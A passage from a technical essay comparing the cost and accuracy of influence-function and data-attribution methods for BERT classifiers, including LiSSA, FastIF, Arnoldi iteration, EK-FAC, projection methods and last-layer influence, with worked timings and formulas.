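Including this time changes the comparison considerably, especially when there are few test examples. At the K-80's speed, similarity scores for a single test example take about two minutes if the training vectors aren't already stored, while top-layer influence takes five. With 100 test examples, top-layer influence takes about 230 times as long as the similarity method. For the full SST-2 test set, the similarity method needs under three minutes to run the model on all 8,741 training and test sentences, and top-layer influence takes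 about 3,400 times as long. These ratios would be somewhat higher if both times came from the same card, but still far below 3 million.

Both representation similarity and last-layer influence must first run the model on every sentence. The reported times exclude this step, and without it representation similarity is 100 times faster. With it included, last-layer influence takes at most about 10% longer on the SST-2 test set. Speed is therefore a poor reason to prefer one over the other, unless the training vectors are already stored and each new answer has to arrive within milliseconds.

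### All the layers: 500 GPU-hours

Wei and colleagues (2024, revised in 2025) provide the most recent figure for a BERT-sized classifier. With the LiSSA settings described in the previous section, they computed influence over all of BERT-base's parameters for 100 test examples. They also ran LiSSA on ResNet-9, a much smaller image classifier, for 100 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton approximation and with the true Hessian took about 500 GPU-hours in total over the two datasets. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.)

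They don't divide the total any further. The true-Hessian run on SST-2 did not finish, which leaves three sets of 100 estimates. Splitting the total evenly among them gives 1 hour and 40 minutes per test example. BERT probably took more than an even share because it is much larger than ResNet-9. If BERT took all 500 hours, each of its test examples took five hours. The total may also include attempts with scales at which LiSSA diverged. They scored only 50 training examples for each dataset, so almost none of the time can have gone into training gradients.

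The further training used to judge LiSSA's scores took about 12 minutes per run on BERT. For 50 training examples, with 100 random orderings of the data each, that comes to 5,000 runs and about 1,000 GPU-hours. But most of the benefit of averaging over orderings came from the first 10 or 20, which would have taken only 100 to 200 GPU-hours. That may well be less than LiSSA took on the same task.

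Further training can therefore compete with LiSSA when someone already has a short list of suspect training examples. The same runs can be reused for every test example, since the further-trained models only have to be evaluated on more sentences. But the number of runs grows with the number of training examples. With ten orderings for each of SST-2's 67,000 training sentences, further training would take about 15 years on one processor.

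### Faster hardware and the growth with m

A faster processor shortens the time per test example, but the program must still repeat the work for each one. In the Hugging Face timings, the V100 fine-tuned BERT about 20 times as fast as the K-80. A 20-fold speed-up would cut the 6.3 days to under eight hours, but a test set of about 36,000 examples would again take 6.3 days. Similarly, eight Titans could finish the SST-2 test set in 19 hours but would still use 152 GPU-hours.

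Better hardware also speeds up the faster methods, so the ratios between methods change little. LiSSA probably gains less than they do, because its sequential steps on small batches cannot fully use a large processor, while the faster methods can run the model over the training set in big batches.

Some recent methods move work out of the loop over test examples, so that each test example adds much less computation, though the total still grows with m. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) proposes simulating each training example's effect on the parameters in advance and storing the results, so that a new test example needs only forward passes.

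EK-FAC, which the next section explains, builds an approximate inverse Hessian once and reuses it for every test example. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) says that this first step takes a lot of time and storage regardless of the number of test examples, and that it is worthwhile only for someone who wants enough influence scores to justify this.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for large language models, shows how much difference such sharing can make. Its times are for a whole attribution task on an A6000 GPU, rather than for a single test example.

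| Model | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 18 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 hours | No time reported |

Even the two smaller models have about nine times as many parameters as BERT-base, yet EK-FAC, the Hessian-based method, took only 2.5 to 10 times as long as gradient similarity. Both methods compute gradients for the training examples, and EK-FAC doesn't approximate the inverse Hessian again for each test example. The ratio on BERT was 30,000, but there the slower method repeated nearly all its work for each test example, and the faster one had done most of its work before the timing began.

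Some questions about a test set don't require a separate score for each test example. The influence formula is linear in the test gradient, so a training example's influence on the total loss over many test examples is the sum of its influences on each. A program can therefore add up the test gradients and run LiSSA once. Wei and colleagues mention summing over test examples as an option. For all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences, this would take about five minutes plus the time for the test gradients, instead of six days. Summing would suit someone who wants to know which training pairs contribute most to a classifier's errors on HANS as a group. However, the summed score cannot link a training pair to a particular error, and a pair that helps on some test examples and hurts on others may get a score near zero.

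## Making the Hessian-based estimate cheaper

A program can save time by doing less work for each test example, or by doing more of the work once and sharing it among test examples. FastIF, which Guo and colleagues designed for BERT classifiers, does less work for each test example. Their baseline of at least two hours per MNLI example covered only about two of BERT's layers. FastIF changes three things:

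1. It scores only a shortlist, made up of the k training examples whose final vectors in the model are closest to the test example's. A nearest-neighbour search finds them very quickly once the program has run the model on the training set.
2. It runs LiSSA with one training example per step, for 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and averages up to four repeats, instead of doing a single run with large batches.
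3. It spreads the repeats, and then the shortlist's gradients, over several processors.

Guo and colleagues timed ten MNLI examples on V100 graphics processors.

| Training examples scored | Original LiSSA settings, 1 processor | New settings, 1 processor | New settings, 4 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 392,702 | At least 2 hours | – | – |
| 10,000 nearest | 14.72 minutes | 6.61 minutes | 2.36 minutes |
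| 1,000 nearest | 10.93 minutes | 3.13 minutes | 1.46 minutes |

### Where FastIF saves time

The two lower rows differ only in the number of training gradients, so the difference between their times gives the time per gradient. With the original settings, 9,000 extra candidates add 3.8 minutes, or about 0.025 seconds each. A thousand candidates take about 25 seconds, which leaves 10.5 minutes for the inverse-Hessian-vector product. With the new settings on one processor, the same subtraction gives 0.023 seconds per gradient and 2.7 minutes for the product.

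Computing the gradients for all 392,702 training pairs at 0.025 seconds each takes about 2 hours and 45 minutes, which is 94% of the baseline's full time of close to three hours. The shortlist therefore saves far more time on MNLI than the faster solver does. On SST-2, a shortlist could save little time, because all 6,920 gradients would take under three minutes at this speed.

Splitting the work for one test example across four processors cuts the time for the gradients almost fourfold but only halves the time for the inverse-Hessian-vector product. When there are many test examples, it is faster to give each processor a different one. With shortlists of 1,000, four processors finish an example every 47 seconds on average this way, compared with every 88 seconds when they all work on the same one.

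The gradients themselves are slow. The Hugging Face timings imply about 0.0025 seconds per gradient when a V100 fine-tunes BERT in batches, a tenth of the time here. Influence scores don't actually require separate training gradients. They require only the dot product of each one with the solver's output u, which is the rate at which that example's loss changes as the parameters move along u. Two forward passes approximate it, with δ a small number:

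∇L(z)ᵀu ≈ [L(z; θ + δu) − L(z; θ)] / δ

A program can do this for a whole batch at once. If it ran as fast as fine-tuning, scoring all of MNLI would take roughly 11 minutes instead of 2 hours and 45 minutes. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) uses an exact version of this technique, called forward-mode differentiation.

### What the shortlist misses

The shortlist is useful only if it contains the influential examples. To check, Guo and colleagues computed influence over the whole training set for 100 test examples, half of which the model had got wrong. A shortlist of the 5,000 nearest neighbours contained about 20% of the most influential training examples, and one of 50,000 contained close to 60%. Random shortlists of the same sizes would contain 1.3% and 13%. Choosing the nearest neighbours is therefore better than choosing at random, but it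 still misses many of the most influential examples.

The fastest time in the table comes from a shortlist of 1,000, which cannot contain more of the influential examples than a shortlist of 5,000 does. The shortlist behind the 82-fold speed-up that Guo and colleagues report therefore misses at least four-fifths of the most influential examples. By the timings above, a shortlist of 50,000 would take about 22 minutes on one processor, which is eight times faster than the baseline, but it still misses two-fifths of the most influential examples.

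These figures seem to conflict with the same paper's finding that FastIF's scores correlate closely with the full method's (97% to nearly 100% over 20 test examples, depending on the measure). Guo and colleagues don't say which training examples the correlations cover, but they almost certainly cover only the shortlist, because FastIF doesn't score any others. If so, the correlations show that the new LiSSA settings barely change the scores, but they aren't evidence about the examples that the shortlist left out.

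Guo and colleagues also retrained the model after removing up to 100 influential training examples, for ten test predictions. Removing helpful examples raised the test loss, and removing harmful ones lowered it. Removing the examples FastIF chose had about as much effect as removing those chosen by the full method, and generally more than removing random ones. A shortlist can therefore miss most of the top examples and still contain many that affect the prediction.

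FastIF suits someone who wants to find some influential examples quickly. Guo and colleagues used it to map influences on 400 wrong predictions. At 1.46 minutes each, this takes about ten hours, while the baseline would have taken seven weeks. FastIF is a poor choice for finding every training example behind an error. Schioppa and colleagues warn that scoring only a subset of the training examples can attribute errors to the wrong ones, and that it isn't enough for finding mislabelled data.

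### Processing test examples together

When only the influence on the total test loss matters, a program can sum the test gradients and run LiSSA once. For more detail, it can group the test examples, for instance by type of HANS error, and do this once for each group.

Even when every test example needs its own scores, the program can process test examples in blocks and compute each training gradient once per block. For the top five layers, the vectors that LiSSA produces for a block of 50 test examples take up about 7 gigabytes.

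On MNLI, with Guo and colleagues' original settings, processing test examples in blocks of 50 would reduce the time spent computing training gradients to 3.3 minutes per test example. Adding 10.5 minutes for LiSSA gives just under 14 minutes, slightly less than with a shortlist of 10,000. The block method also scores every training example, so with 50 test examples to process, there is no reason to use a shortlist and risk missing influential ones.

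Larger blocks require smaller vectors. Roger Grosse and colleagues, who applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, stored each layer's part of the vector as two thin matrices whose product has rank 32. For BERT's top five layers, this would cut storage from 142 to about 9 megabytes per test example. It should lose little for short texts, because the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-1 matrix per word fragment. A sentence of 25 fragments has a gradient of rank 25 at most, although multiplying by the inverse Hessian can raise the rank.

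### Arnoldi iteration

LiSSA retains nothing about the Hessian from one test example to the next. Schioppa and colleagues instead use Arnoldi iteration, a method from 1951, to build a compact description of the Hessian that serves for all of them:

1. Start with a random vector and multiply it by the Hessian 200 times, estimating each product from 512 training examples. After each product, subtract the components along all earlier vectors and rescale the result to length 1.
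2. Collect the dot products from step 1 in a table of 200 by 200 numbers. The table describes how the Hessian acts on the space that the vectors span, and a computer can find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors in moments.
3. Keep the 10 to 100 eigenvalues that are largest in absolute size, h₁, h₂ and so on, with their eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on.
4. For every training and test example, compute the dot product of its gradient with each eigenvector.

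The influence score is then

I(z, t) ≈ −Σₖ (eₖᵀ∇L(t)) (eₖᵀ∇L(z)) / hₖ

A training gradient over BERT's top five layers shrinks from 35.4 million numbers to at most 100, and the reduced gradients for the whole SST-2 training set take up less than 3 megabytes. The Hessian and the training gradients need to be computed only once. Each new test example then requires only its own gradient and some short sums.

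Schioppa and colleagues report that Arnoldi iteration was about 10,000 times as fast as LiSSA on an 800,000-parameter network that recognises handwritten digits. They scored each image's influence on the loss for that same image, which requires a separate LiSSA run per image. LiSSA took 4,900 seconds with only ten steps per run, and Arnoldi took 0.2 seconds, excluding the 353 seconds for steps 1 to 3. Including those steps reduces the speed-up to about 14-fold, though it would grow with the number of images.

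Steps 1 to 3 took 139 minutes for a translation model on 16 cores of a Google TPU, a specialised AI processor, and 15 hours for an image model with 300 million parameters on four cores. The experiments did not include BERT, but the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model of BERT-base's size might take five or six hours on four cores, and its top five layers about a third of that.

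Arnoldi iteration keeps the directions with the highest curvature, but the inverse Hessian gives the most weight to those with the lowest. In the earlier example with curvatures of 4 and 0.1, the score was 0.25 + 10, so keeping only the larger eigenvalue would give 0.25 instead of 10.25. Schioppa and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that sampling noise distorts the estimate most in low-curvature directions. They show that the variance of the estimate along an eigenvector with curvature h grows roughly as 1/h², so a tenfold drop in curvature raises the variance about a hundredfold. They also cite evidence that training mostly moves the parameters along high-curvature directions.

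Their experiments partly support this. In a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, Arnoldi iteration with enough eigenvalues found deliberately mislabelled images better than the exact Hessian did. The experiment closest to a fine-tuned BERT used a pretrained image model fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. There, Arnoldi iteration did about as well as using random directions and no Hessian. Either the steep directions are not the ones that matter in fine-tuning, or that task doesn't require the Hessian.

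### EK-FAC and DataInf

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) covers flat directions as well as steep ones, but makes strong assumptions about the Hessian's structure. Grosse and colleagues applied it to influence functions. EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton version of the Hessian, treats each layer separately, and assumes that the inputs to a weight matrix are statistically independent of the gradients with respect to its outputs. The Hessian for that weight matrix then factors into two much smaller matrices, which contain the covariances of the inputs and of the output gradients.

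For one of BERT's matrices of 768 by 3,072, the Hessian has 5.6 trillion entries and the two tables have 10 million. The one-off work has three parts:

1. A pass over the training data collects the two tables for each weight matrix.
2. The program computes the eigenvectors of each table. The time for this grows with the cube of the table's width.
3. A second pass measures the actual curvature along each pair of eigenvectors, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence.

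For a new test example, the program expresses the gradient in terms of these eigenvectors, divides each entry by its curvature plus the damping, and converts the result back. For all twelve of BERT's layers this takes about a trillion operations, or a tenth of a second at ten trillion operations per second. Guo and colleagues needed 10.5 minutes with LiSSA for about two layers.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* points out that more data cannot remove the errors caused by EK-FAC's assumptions. EK-FAC also covers only linear and convolutional layers, but linear layers hold nearly all of the 85 million parameters in BERT's twelve transformer layers. ASTRA, a 2025 method, refines EK-FAC's estimate with LiSSA-like steps. This corrects some of the error caused by EK-FAC's assumptions but again requires hundreds of steps per test example.

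EK-FAC still has to compute the training gradients, which can take up most of the total time. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, timed it on an H200, a far newer card than the V100. The model was GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, close to BERT-base in size, and the training set had 232,585 sequences of 512 word fragments. The one-off work took 7 hours. Scoring 487 test sequences took another 20 hours, or about two and a half minutes each. Other methods in the same study computed all the training gradients in about 15 minutes, so EK-FAC's 20 hours was enough time for 80 passes over the training set. Scoring the test sequences in larger blocks would probably have made the 20 hours much shorter.

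DataInf, which Yongchan Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2024, requires neither iterations nor eigenvectors. It approximates the Hessian by averaging the matrix ggᵀ over training gradients g. It then replaces the inverse of the average with the average of the inverses, because each single inverse has a simple formula:

(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) [I − ggᵀ / (λ + gᵀg)]

Multiplying this by a test gradient requires only dot products, so the inverse-Hessian-vector product takes one pass over the training gradients. But averaging the inverses instead of inverting the average can be very inaccurate. Suppose two training examples have squared gradients of 0 and 2 along some direction, and the damping is 0.1. The inverse of the average is 1/1.1 = 0.91, but the average of the inverses is 5.2. With damping of 10, the two numbers agree to within 1%.

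Li and colleagues note that DataInf's experiments focused on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA also solves the storage problem. Applied at rank 8 to two matrices per layer of BERT-base, it leaves about 295,000 trainable parameters, so the gradients for all of SST-2 take 8 gigabytes instead of a terabyte.

### Storing compressed gradients

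Random projection compresses the gradients of a model fine-tuned in the usual way. TRAK, from 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a vector of D numbers, where D is usually in the thousands. Dot products between these short vectors roughly match those between the full gradients. TRAK then builds its Hessian approximation from the short vectors, so the matrix has only D² entries and is easy to invert. TRAK also averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, which reduces noise but adds to the one-off computation.

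With D = 4,096, the random matrix for BERT's top five layers would have 145 billion entries. LoGRA (2024) avoids such a large matrix by multiplying each layer's gradient by two small random matrices, one on each side. For example, it can reduce a 768 by 3,072 gradient to 48 by 192, or from 2.4 million numbers to 9,216.

LoRIF compresses further by replacing each small gradient matrix with the product of one column and one row, which takes 240 numbers instead of 9,216, or with the sum of a few such products. It also keeps the Hessian approximation's curvature only in the directions where it is highest, and treats it as zero in the others. Damping alone then sets the weight of those other directions, which Arnoldi iteration discards. For example, with curvatures of 4 and 0.001, damping of 0.1 and both gradients equal to (1, 1), the exact score is 10.14. LoRIF's rule gives 10.24, and discarding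 the low-curvature direction gives 0.24.

Li and colleagues compared these methods on GPT2-small. To measure accuracy, they trained new models on 100 random halves of the training data and correlated the models' test losses with the losses that the influence scores predicted. A correlation of 1 would be perfect.

| Method | One-off time | Time for 487 test sequences | Stored training gradients | Correlation |
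|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 7 hours | 20 hours | None | 0.39 |
| LoGRA, light compression | 37 minutes | 211 seconds | 575 GiB | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, light compression | 6 hours | 287 seconds | 511 GiB | 0.34 |
| LoGRA, heavy compression | 16 minutes | 16 seconds | 36 GiB | 0.14 |
| LoRIF, heavy compression | 18 minutes | 3 seconds | 4 GiB | 0.14 |

The projection methods take well under a second per test sequence, mostly to read stored gradients from disk. But heavy compression reduces accuracy by more than half. LoRIF's second compression is cruder than it appears in the table, since a single column and row capture only 30% to 38% of the squared size of GPT2-small's projected gradients. It still works because the space it saves allows a larger D, which matters more than the lost detail.

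A BERT user with a small training set may not need LoRIF's column-and-row step. Without that step, and with a large D, LoRIF's correlation was 0.39, about the same as EK-FAC's, and it used 10 megabytes of storage per training example. That is 2.3 terabytes for Li and colleagues' training set but about 73 gigabytes for SST-2, which fits on an ordinary drive.

Small training sets allow another shortcut. Write K for the n by n table of dot products between training gradients, and k for the n dot products of the training gradients with the test gradient. If the Hessian approximation is the average of ggᵀ over the training set, then, apart from the sign, the influence scores of all n training examples are

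(K/n + λI)⁻¹ k

This is exact for that approximation, with or without projection. For SST-2, K takes up 192 megabytes and a processor can invert it in about a second, so using the Hessian takes almost no more time or memory than computing gradient dot products alone. For the full MNLI training set, K would take up more than 600 gigabytes.

Averaging ggᵀ greatly underestimates the curvature from training sentences that a fine-tuned BERT fits well if g is computed from each example's actual label, as in TRAK, LoGRA, LoRIF and DataInf. EK-FAC instead draws labels at random from the model's own predictions, which matches the Gauss-Newton curvature on average. With two labels and a correct-label probability of q, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − q)² for the actual label and, on average, to q(1 − q) for drawn labels. At q = 0.99, the second is 99 times as large as the first. When the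 curvature is underestimated this much, the damping outweighs it, and the scores move closer to plain dot products.

### How short the projected gradients can be

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without damping, D must be at least the rank of the Hessian approximation. If D is smaller, the projection loses some direction with nonzero curvature, and the error is unbounded. Random projection is usually justified because it preserves distances between vectors, which requires D to grow only with the logarithm of the number of vectors, but this is not enough for influence, which depends on an inverse. In a large model the rank is usually close to n, so SST-2 would require nearly 7,000 numbers per example and the full MNLI training set nearly 400,000.

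With damping λ, D only has to grow with the effective dimension, which is the sum of h/(h + λ) over all curvatures h. A direction adds about 1 to this sum if its curvature is much larger than λ, and almost 0 if it is much smaller. Suppose a Hessian has ten directions with a curvature of 10 and a thousand with a curvature of 0.01. Its rank is 1,010, but its effective dimension is about 510 with damping of 0.01 and 101 with damping of 0.1. Halving the permitted error requires D to be four times as large.

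Hu and colleagues also identify an error that affects only new test examples. Part of a test gradient may lie in directions where the training examples have no curvature. That part should have no effect on the influence score, but a random projection mixes it with the rest. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, and their bound on it rises steeply as the damping falls. A BERT user who reduces the damping to give the Hessian more weight should therefore also increase D.

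### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (ICLR 2026) avoids the Hessian. The method starts from the trained parameters and takes hundreds or thousands of small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the parameters back towards their starting point. At each step it records the loss on every training and test example. If the losses on a training example and a test example tend to rise and fall together, the training example is helpful. The influence is minus the covariance of the two losses. To a first approximation, this equals the damped influence function, with the penalty acting as the damping.

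The method has no separate fitting stage, but each recorded step requires a forward pass on every training and test example. It therefore suits very large models with few examples to score. On language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 400 training sequences and 18 test prompts, it was up to a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, which spent most of its time on one-off work. On an image classifier with 2 million parameters, EK-FAC was about five times faster, and the two were similarly accurate.

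The result most relevant to BERT is less encouraging. On Pythia-14M, a small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the sampling method's correlation with retraining was only 0.11, even after a wide search for good settings. EK-FAC reached 0.22 and plain gradient dot products reached 0.20, with standard deviations above 0.1, so using the Hessian barely helped. It helped a lot in Li and colleagues' experiment on GPT2-small, where leaving it out reduced the correlation from 0.31 to 0.06 with lightly compressed gradients. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a fine-tuned BERT is more like the Pythia model, which was also fine-tuned, than like GPT2-small, which was trained from scratch.

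### When the one-off work pays off

If a method takes P units of computation once and c units per test example, and LiSSA takes C units per test example, the method takes less computation in total once there are more than P / (C − c) test examples. The table applies this formula to BERT's top five layers on SST-2. One unit is one gradient. A Hessian-vector product also counts as one unit, and a forward pass counts as a third of a unit. With 5,000 steps, LiSSA takes 86,921 units per test example at a batch size of 16, and 11,921 units at a batch size of 1.

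| Method | One-off units | Units per test example | Cheaper than LiSSA, batch 16, from | Cheaper than LiSSA, batch 1, from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (LoGRA, LoRIF) | 6,920 | 1 | 1st test example | 1st test example |
| EK-FAC, one block of test examples | 20,760 | 1 | 1st | 2nd |
| Arnoldi iteration | 109,320 | 1 | 2nd | 10th |
| Bayesian influence, 1,000 recorded steps | 2.4 million | 333 | 28th | 205th |

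The figure for EK-FAC covers its two fitting passes and one pass to score the whole block. The counts leave out computing eigenvectors, disk access and idle hardware, which can take more time than the gradients. On GPT2-small, EK-FAC's one-off work took as long as 28 gradient passes, partly because the program kept moving data between the processor and main memory. At 28 passes, EK-FAC would need less compute than LiSSA from the 3rd test example with batches of 16, and from the 17th with batches of 1. Whether the one-off work takes 2 passes or 28, EK-FAC is a better choice than running LiSSA for each prediction when explaining more than about 20 SST-2 predictions.

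The choice is less clear between two methods that both do most of their computation in advance. With heavy compression, LoRIF takes two minutes longer than LoGRA to prepare but saves 13 seconds per batch of 487 test sequences, so it takes less total time only after about 4,300 sequences. Li and colleagues point out that someone who inspects predictions one at a time may care more about the wait for each answer than about total time.

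## Restricting the estimate to the last linear layer

Most of the methods above work around a Hessian that is too large to store. Last-layer influence avoids this problem by keeping BERT fixed and considering only the linear classifier on top. BERT turns each text into a feature vector of 768 numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The classifier is ordinary logistic regression, so its gradient and Hessian have exact formulas, and a program can invert the Hessian once and reuse the inverse for every test example.

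### The gradient and the Hessian

With two labels, the classifier has 1,536 weights and two biases, which are constants added to the raw scores. A program can treat the biases as weights if it appends a 1 to every feature vector. Write x for the resulting vector of 769 numbers. The raw score of label k is the dot product of x with that label's row of weights, so raising one weight raises the score in proportion to the matching entry of x. The loss changes with the score at the rate qₖ − yₖ, the predicted probability minus the correct value (1 or 0). Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient for row k:

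(qₖ − yₖ) x

The gradient is the prediction error times the feature vector. One forward pass supplies both, so there is no backward pass through BERT.

The earlier split of the Hessian had one part from the loss and one from the curvature of the network. Here the second part is zero, because the raw scores are linear in the weights. The Gauss-Newton approximation is therefore exact, and no curvature is negative. Each training example contributes q(1 − q)xxᵀ, where q is the probability of either label, and the average over the training set is

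M = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

The Hessian has four blocks. The two for pairs of weights in the same row equal M, and the two for pairs in different rows equal −M. The full matrix has 1,538 by 1,538 entries and takes 9.5 megabytes. Building M for SST-2 takes about as much computation as running BERT on one or two sentences.

The errors for the two labels are always equal and opposite, which simplifies the score further. If r is the error for the first label, the damped influence of training example z on test example t is

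I(z, t) = −2 r_t r_z x_tᵀ (2M + λI)⁻¹ x_z

Only a 769 by 769 matrix has to be inverted when there are two labels. This shortcut doesn't work with more labels, and the Hessian then grows with the square of their number. It takes up 21 megabytes for MNLI's three labels but 24 gigabytes for a classifier with 100 labels, which would again require an approximation.

### Why the matrix still needs damping

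Adding the same vector to both rows of weights changes both raw scores by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged. The Hessian therefore has no curvature in half of its directions, and without damping it has no inverse. Any positive damping makes it invertible, and these directions are harmless because no gradient has a component along them.

Nearly flat directions cause more trouble. When the classifier fits the training set well, M has little curvature, because q(1 − q) is small for confident predictions. Features that are correlated across sentences make some directions even flatter. If the classifier can separate the training labels perfectly, as a fine-tuned BERT often nearly can, the loss has no minimum, because scaling up the weights always lowers it further.

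An L2 penalty solves this last problem. It adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which gives the loss a single minimum and adds λ to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal. For a classifier trained to that minimum, the formula above needs no extra damping, and all of Koh and Liang's assumptions hold.

Choosing λ is also easier than it was for LiSSA. Computing all 769 eigenvalues of M takes about a second and shows how many of them are much smaller than a given λ. Trying another λ then only requires dividing by different numbers.

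### Prediction error times similarity

Leaving out the Hessian reduces the score, apart from its sign, to the dot product of two gradients:

∇L(t)ᵀ∇L(z) = 2 r_t r_z (x_tᵀx_z)

The score is the product of the test example's prediction error, the training example's prediction error, and the similarity of their feature vectors. Suppose the test example has an error of 0.1, and two training examples have the same label and feature vectors equally similar to the test example's. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 for one and 0.99 for the other, so their errors are 0.6 and 0.01. Multiplying each by the test error gives 0.06 and 0.001, so the poorly fitted example scores 60 times as high.

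Suppose all feature vectors have the same length and the training set contains an exact copy of the test sentence, with a predicted probability of 0.99. The poorly fitted example, whose error is 60 times as large, still scores higher than the copy unless its cosine similarity to the test sentence is under 1/60. The test error is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on the training error and the similarity. Of these, only the similarity changes with the test example. If training errors vary much more than similarities, the same few badly fitted sentences will therefore rank highest for almost every prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observed this on BERT, where high-loss training examples dominated the influence rankings. Cosine normalisation, which the next section covers, removes the error's size from the score.

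The inverse Hessian changes only the similarity, so the factor of 60 stays. This can still change the ranking, and even the sign. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −0.5) have a dot product of 0.5, but dividing each term by its curvature from the earlier example (4 and 0.1) gives 0.25 − 5 = −4.75.

Koh and Liang tested what each factor contributes, using logistic regression on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the training error, the score overestimated the influence of many images. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label looked helpful, though many were actually harmful, and every other image looked harmful, because pixel values are never negative. BERT's features can be negative, but fine-tuning tends to give texts with the same label similar features, so a plain dot product may cause a similar error.

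### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, reached a similar score by a different route. They add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared last-layer weights and train until the gradient for that layer is zero. At that point the pull of the penalty exactly balances the training gradients, so the weights W must equal a sum over training examples:

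W = −(1/2λn) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the test example's feature vector gives each label's raw score as a sum of n contributions, one per training example. Each contribution is the training example's prediction error for that label times the dot product of its feature vector with the test example's, divided by −2λn.

Representer points split the model's raw score, rather than its loss, into contributions from the training examples, using neither a Hessian nor the test error. The contributions add up exactly to the score, but they don't estimate what would happen if an example were missing. With two labels and the same classifier, they rank training examples in either the same order as last-layer gradient dot products or exactly the reverse order.

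The split is exact only at a stationary point, and ordinary training stops before reaching one. Yeh and colleagues therefore continue training the last layer alone with a more precise optimiser. For a model trained without the penalty, they fit a new last layer to reproduce the old model's output probabilities. On an image classifier, fitting the new layer took less than a minute, and its outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the old model's.

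| Dataset | Representer points, one-off | Representer points, per test image | Influence function, per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 267 seconds |
| Animals with Attributes | 12 seconds | 0.19 seconds | 173 seconds |

The influence functions in this comparison approximated the inverse-Hessian-vector product separately for every image. They covered only the last layer, at least on the animal photographs, so restricting the estimate to that layer does not guarantee speed. For BERT with two labels, inverting the Hessian once removes most of the difference in speed.

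In the same experiments, more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an influence of exactly zero from every training image. When a prediction is very confident, the loss is so flat that its gradient can round to zero. Representer values avoid this because they leave out the test error, and a program that computes last-layer influence can also leave it out when only the ranking matters. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* gives numerical stability as the representer method's advantage over influence functions, and reliance on the final layer's representation as its drawback.

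### The procedure

1. Run BERT once on every training and test text, with dropout off, and store the feature vectors. Even for the full MNLI training set they take up only 1.2 gigabytes.
2. Keep the classifier that fine-tuning produced, or fit a new one with an L2 penalty to the stored vectors. Record each example's prediction error.
3. Build M, add the damping or penalty, and invert the matrix.
4. Multiply each test vector by the inverse, take its dot product with every training vector, and multiply by the errors.

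Step 4 consists of two matrix multiplications. For the whole SST-2 test set, it produces 12.6 million scores and takes about 10 billion scalar multiplications, so the 0.01 seconds per test example that Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported is easily achievable.

In step 2, the scores can describe either the original classifier or a refitted one. The original made the predictions in question, but its training probably stopped before the last layer reached a minimum. A refitted classifier meets the formula's assumptions but may give different predictions. Fitting the new classifier to the old one's probabilities, as Yeh and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise.

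Anyone who relies on scores from another party should also ask which model produced them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes an attack in which the party computing the scores trains a model that is about as accurate as an honestly trained one but produces the influence scores that party wants.

In either case, even an estimate that uses an exact inverse assumes that changing a training example's weight would not change the feature vectors, just as top-layer influence assumes no change in the layers it leaves out.

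### A test with fixed features

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) studied the case where the assumption is true. They trained L2-regularised logistic regression on BERT features for five two-label tasks and looked for a small set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction.

Their simpler algorithm estimates how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability. With two labels, this gives the same ranking as influence on the loss, up to sign. The algorithm then adds up the largest changes until their total is enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. To check the result, they removed all the selected examples and retrained the classifier.

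| Task | Test examples with a set found | Prediction flipped after retraining | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79% | 76% | 484 |
| Essay grades | 9% | 9% | 484 |
| Emotion | 83% | 78% | 524 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 49% | 546 |
| Tweet sentiment | 90% | 73% | 858 |

Both percentages are shares of all test examples, so about 96% of the sets worked for film reviews. Only 81% worked for tweets, where the sets were also the largest. The formula describes an infinitesimal change, so it is not surprising that it becomes less reliable when hundreds of examples are removed together.

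A second algorithm updates the classifier as if the set had been removed, recomputes the influences and looks for a smaller set within the first. It cut the average set size for film reviews from 484 to 303, but the share of predictions that flipped fell from 76% to 72%. Some of its sets contain a single example. In one case, the classifier predicted that a positive review mentioning sex and drugs was negative, and removing one negative training review about a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy" reversed the prediction.

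On a desktop processor without a graphics card, the simpler algorithm took 3 seconds for all 872 film-review test sentences, and the second took about 10 minutes. These times cover the search for the sets but presumably not the computation of BERT's features. Yang and colleagues also compared rankings on the film reviews by removing between 50 and 3,000 examples. Removals based on their influence estimate changed the predictions more than removals based on gradient or representation similarity.

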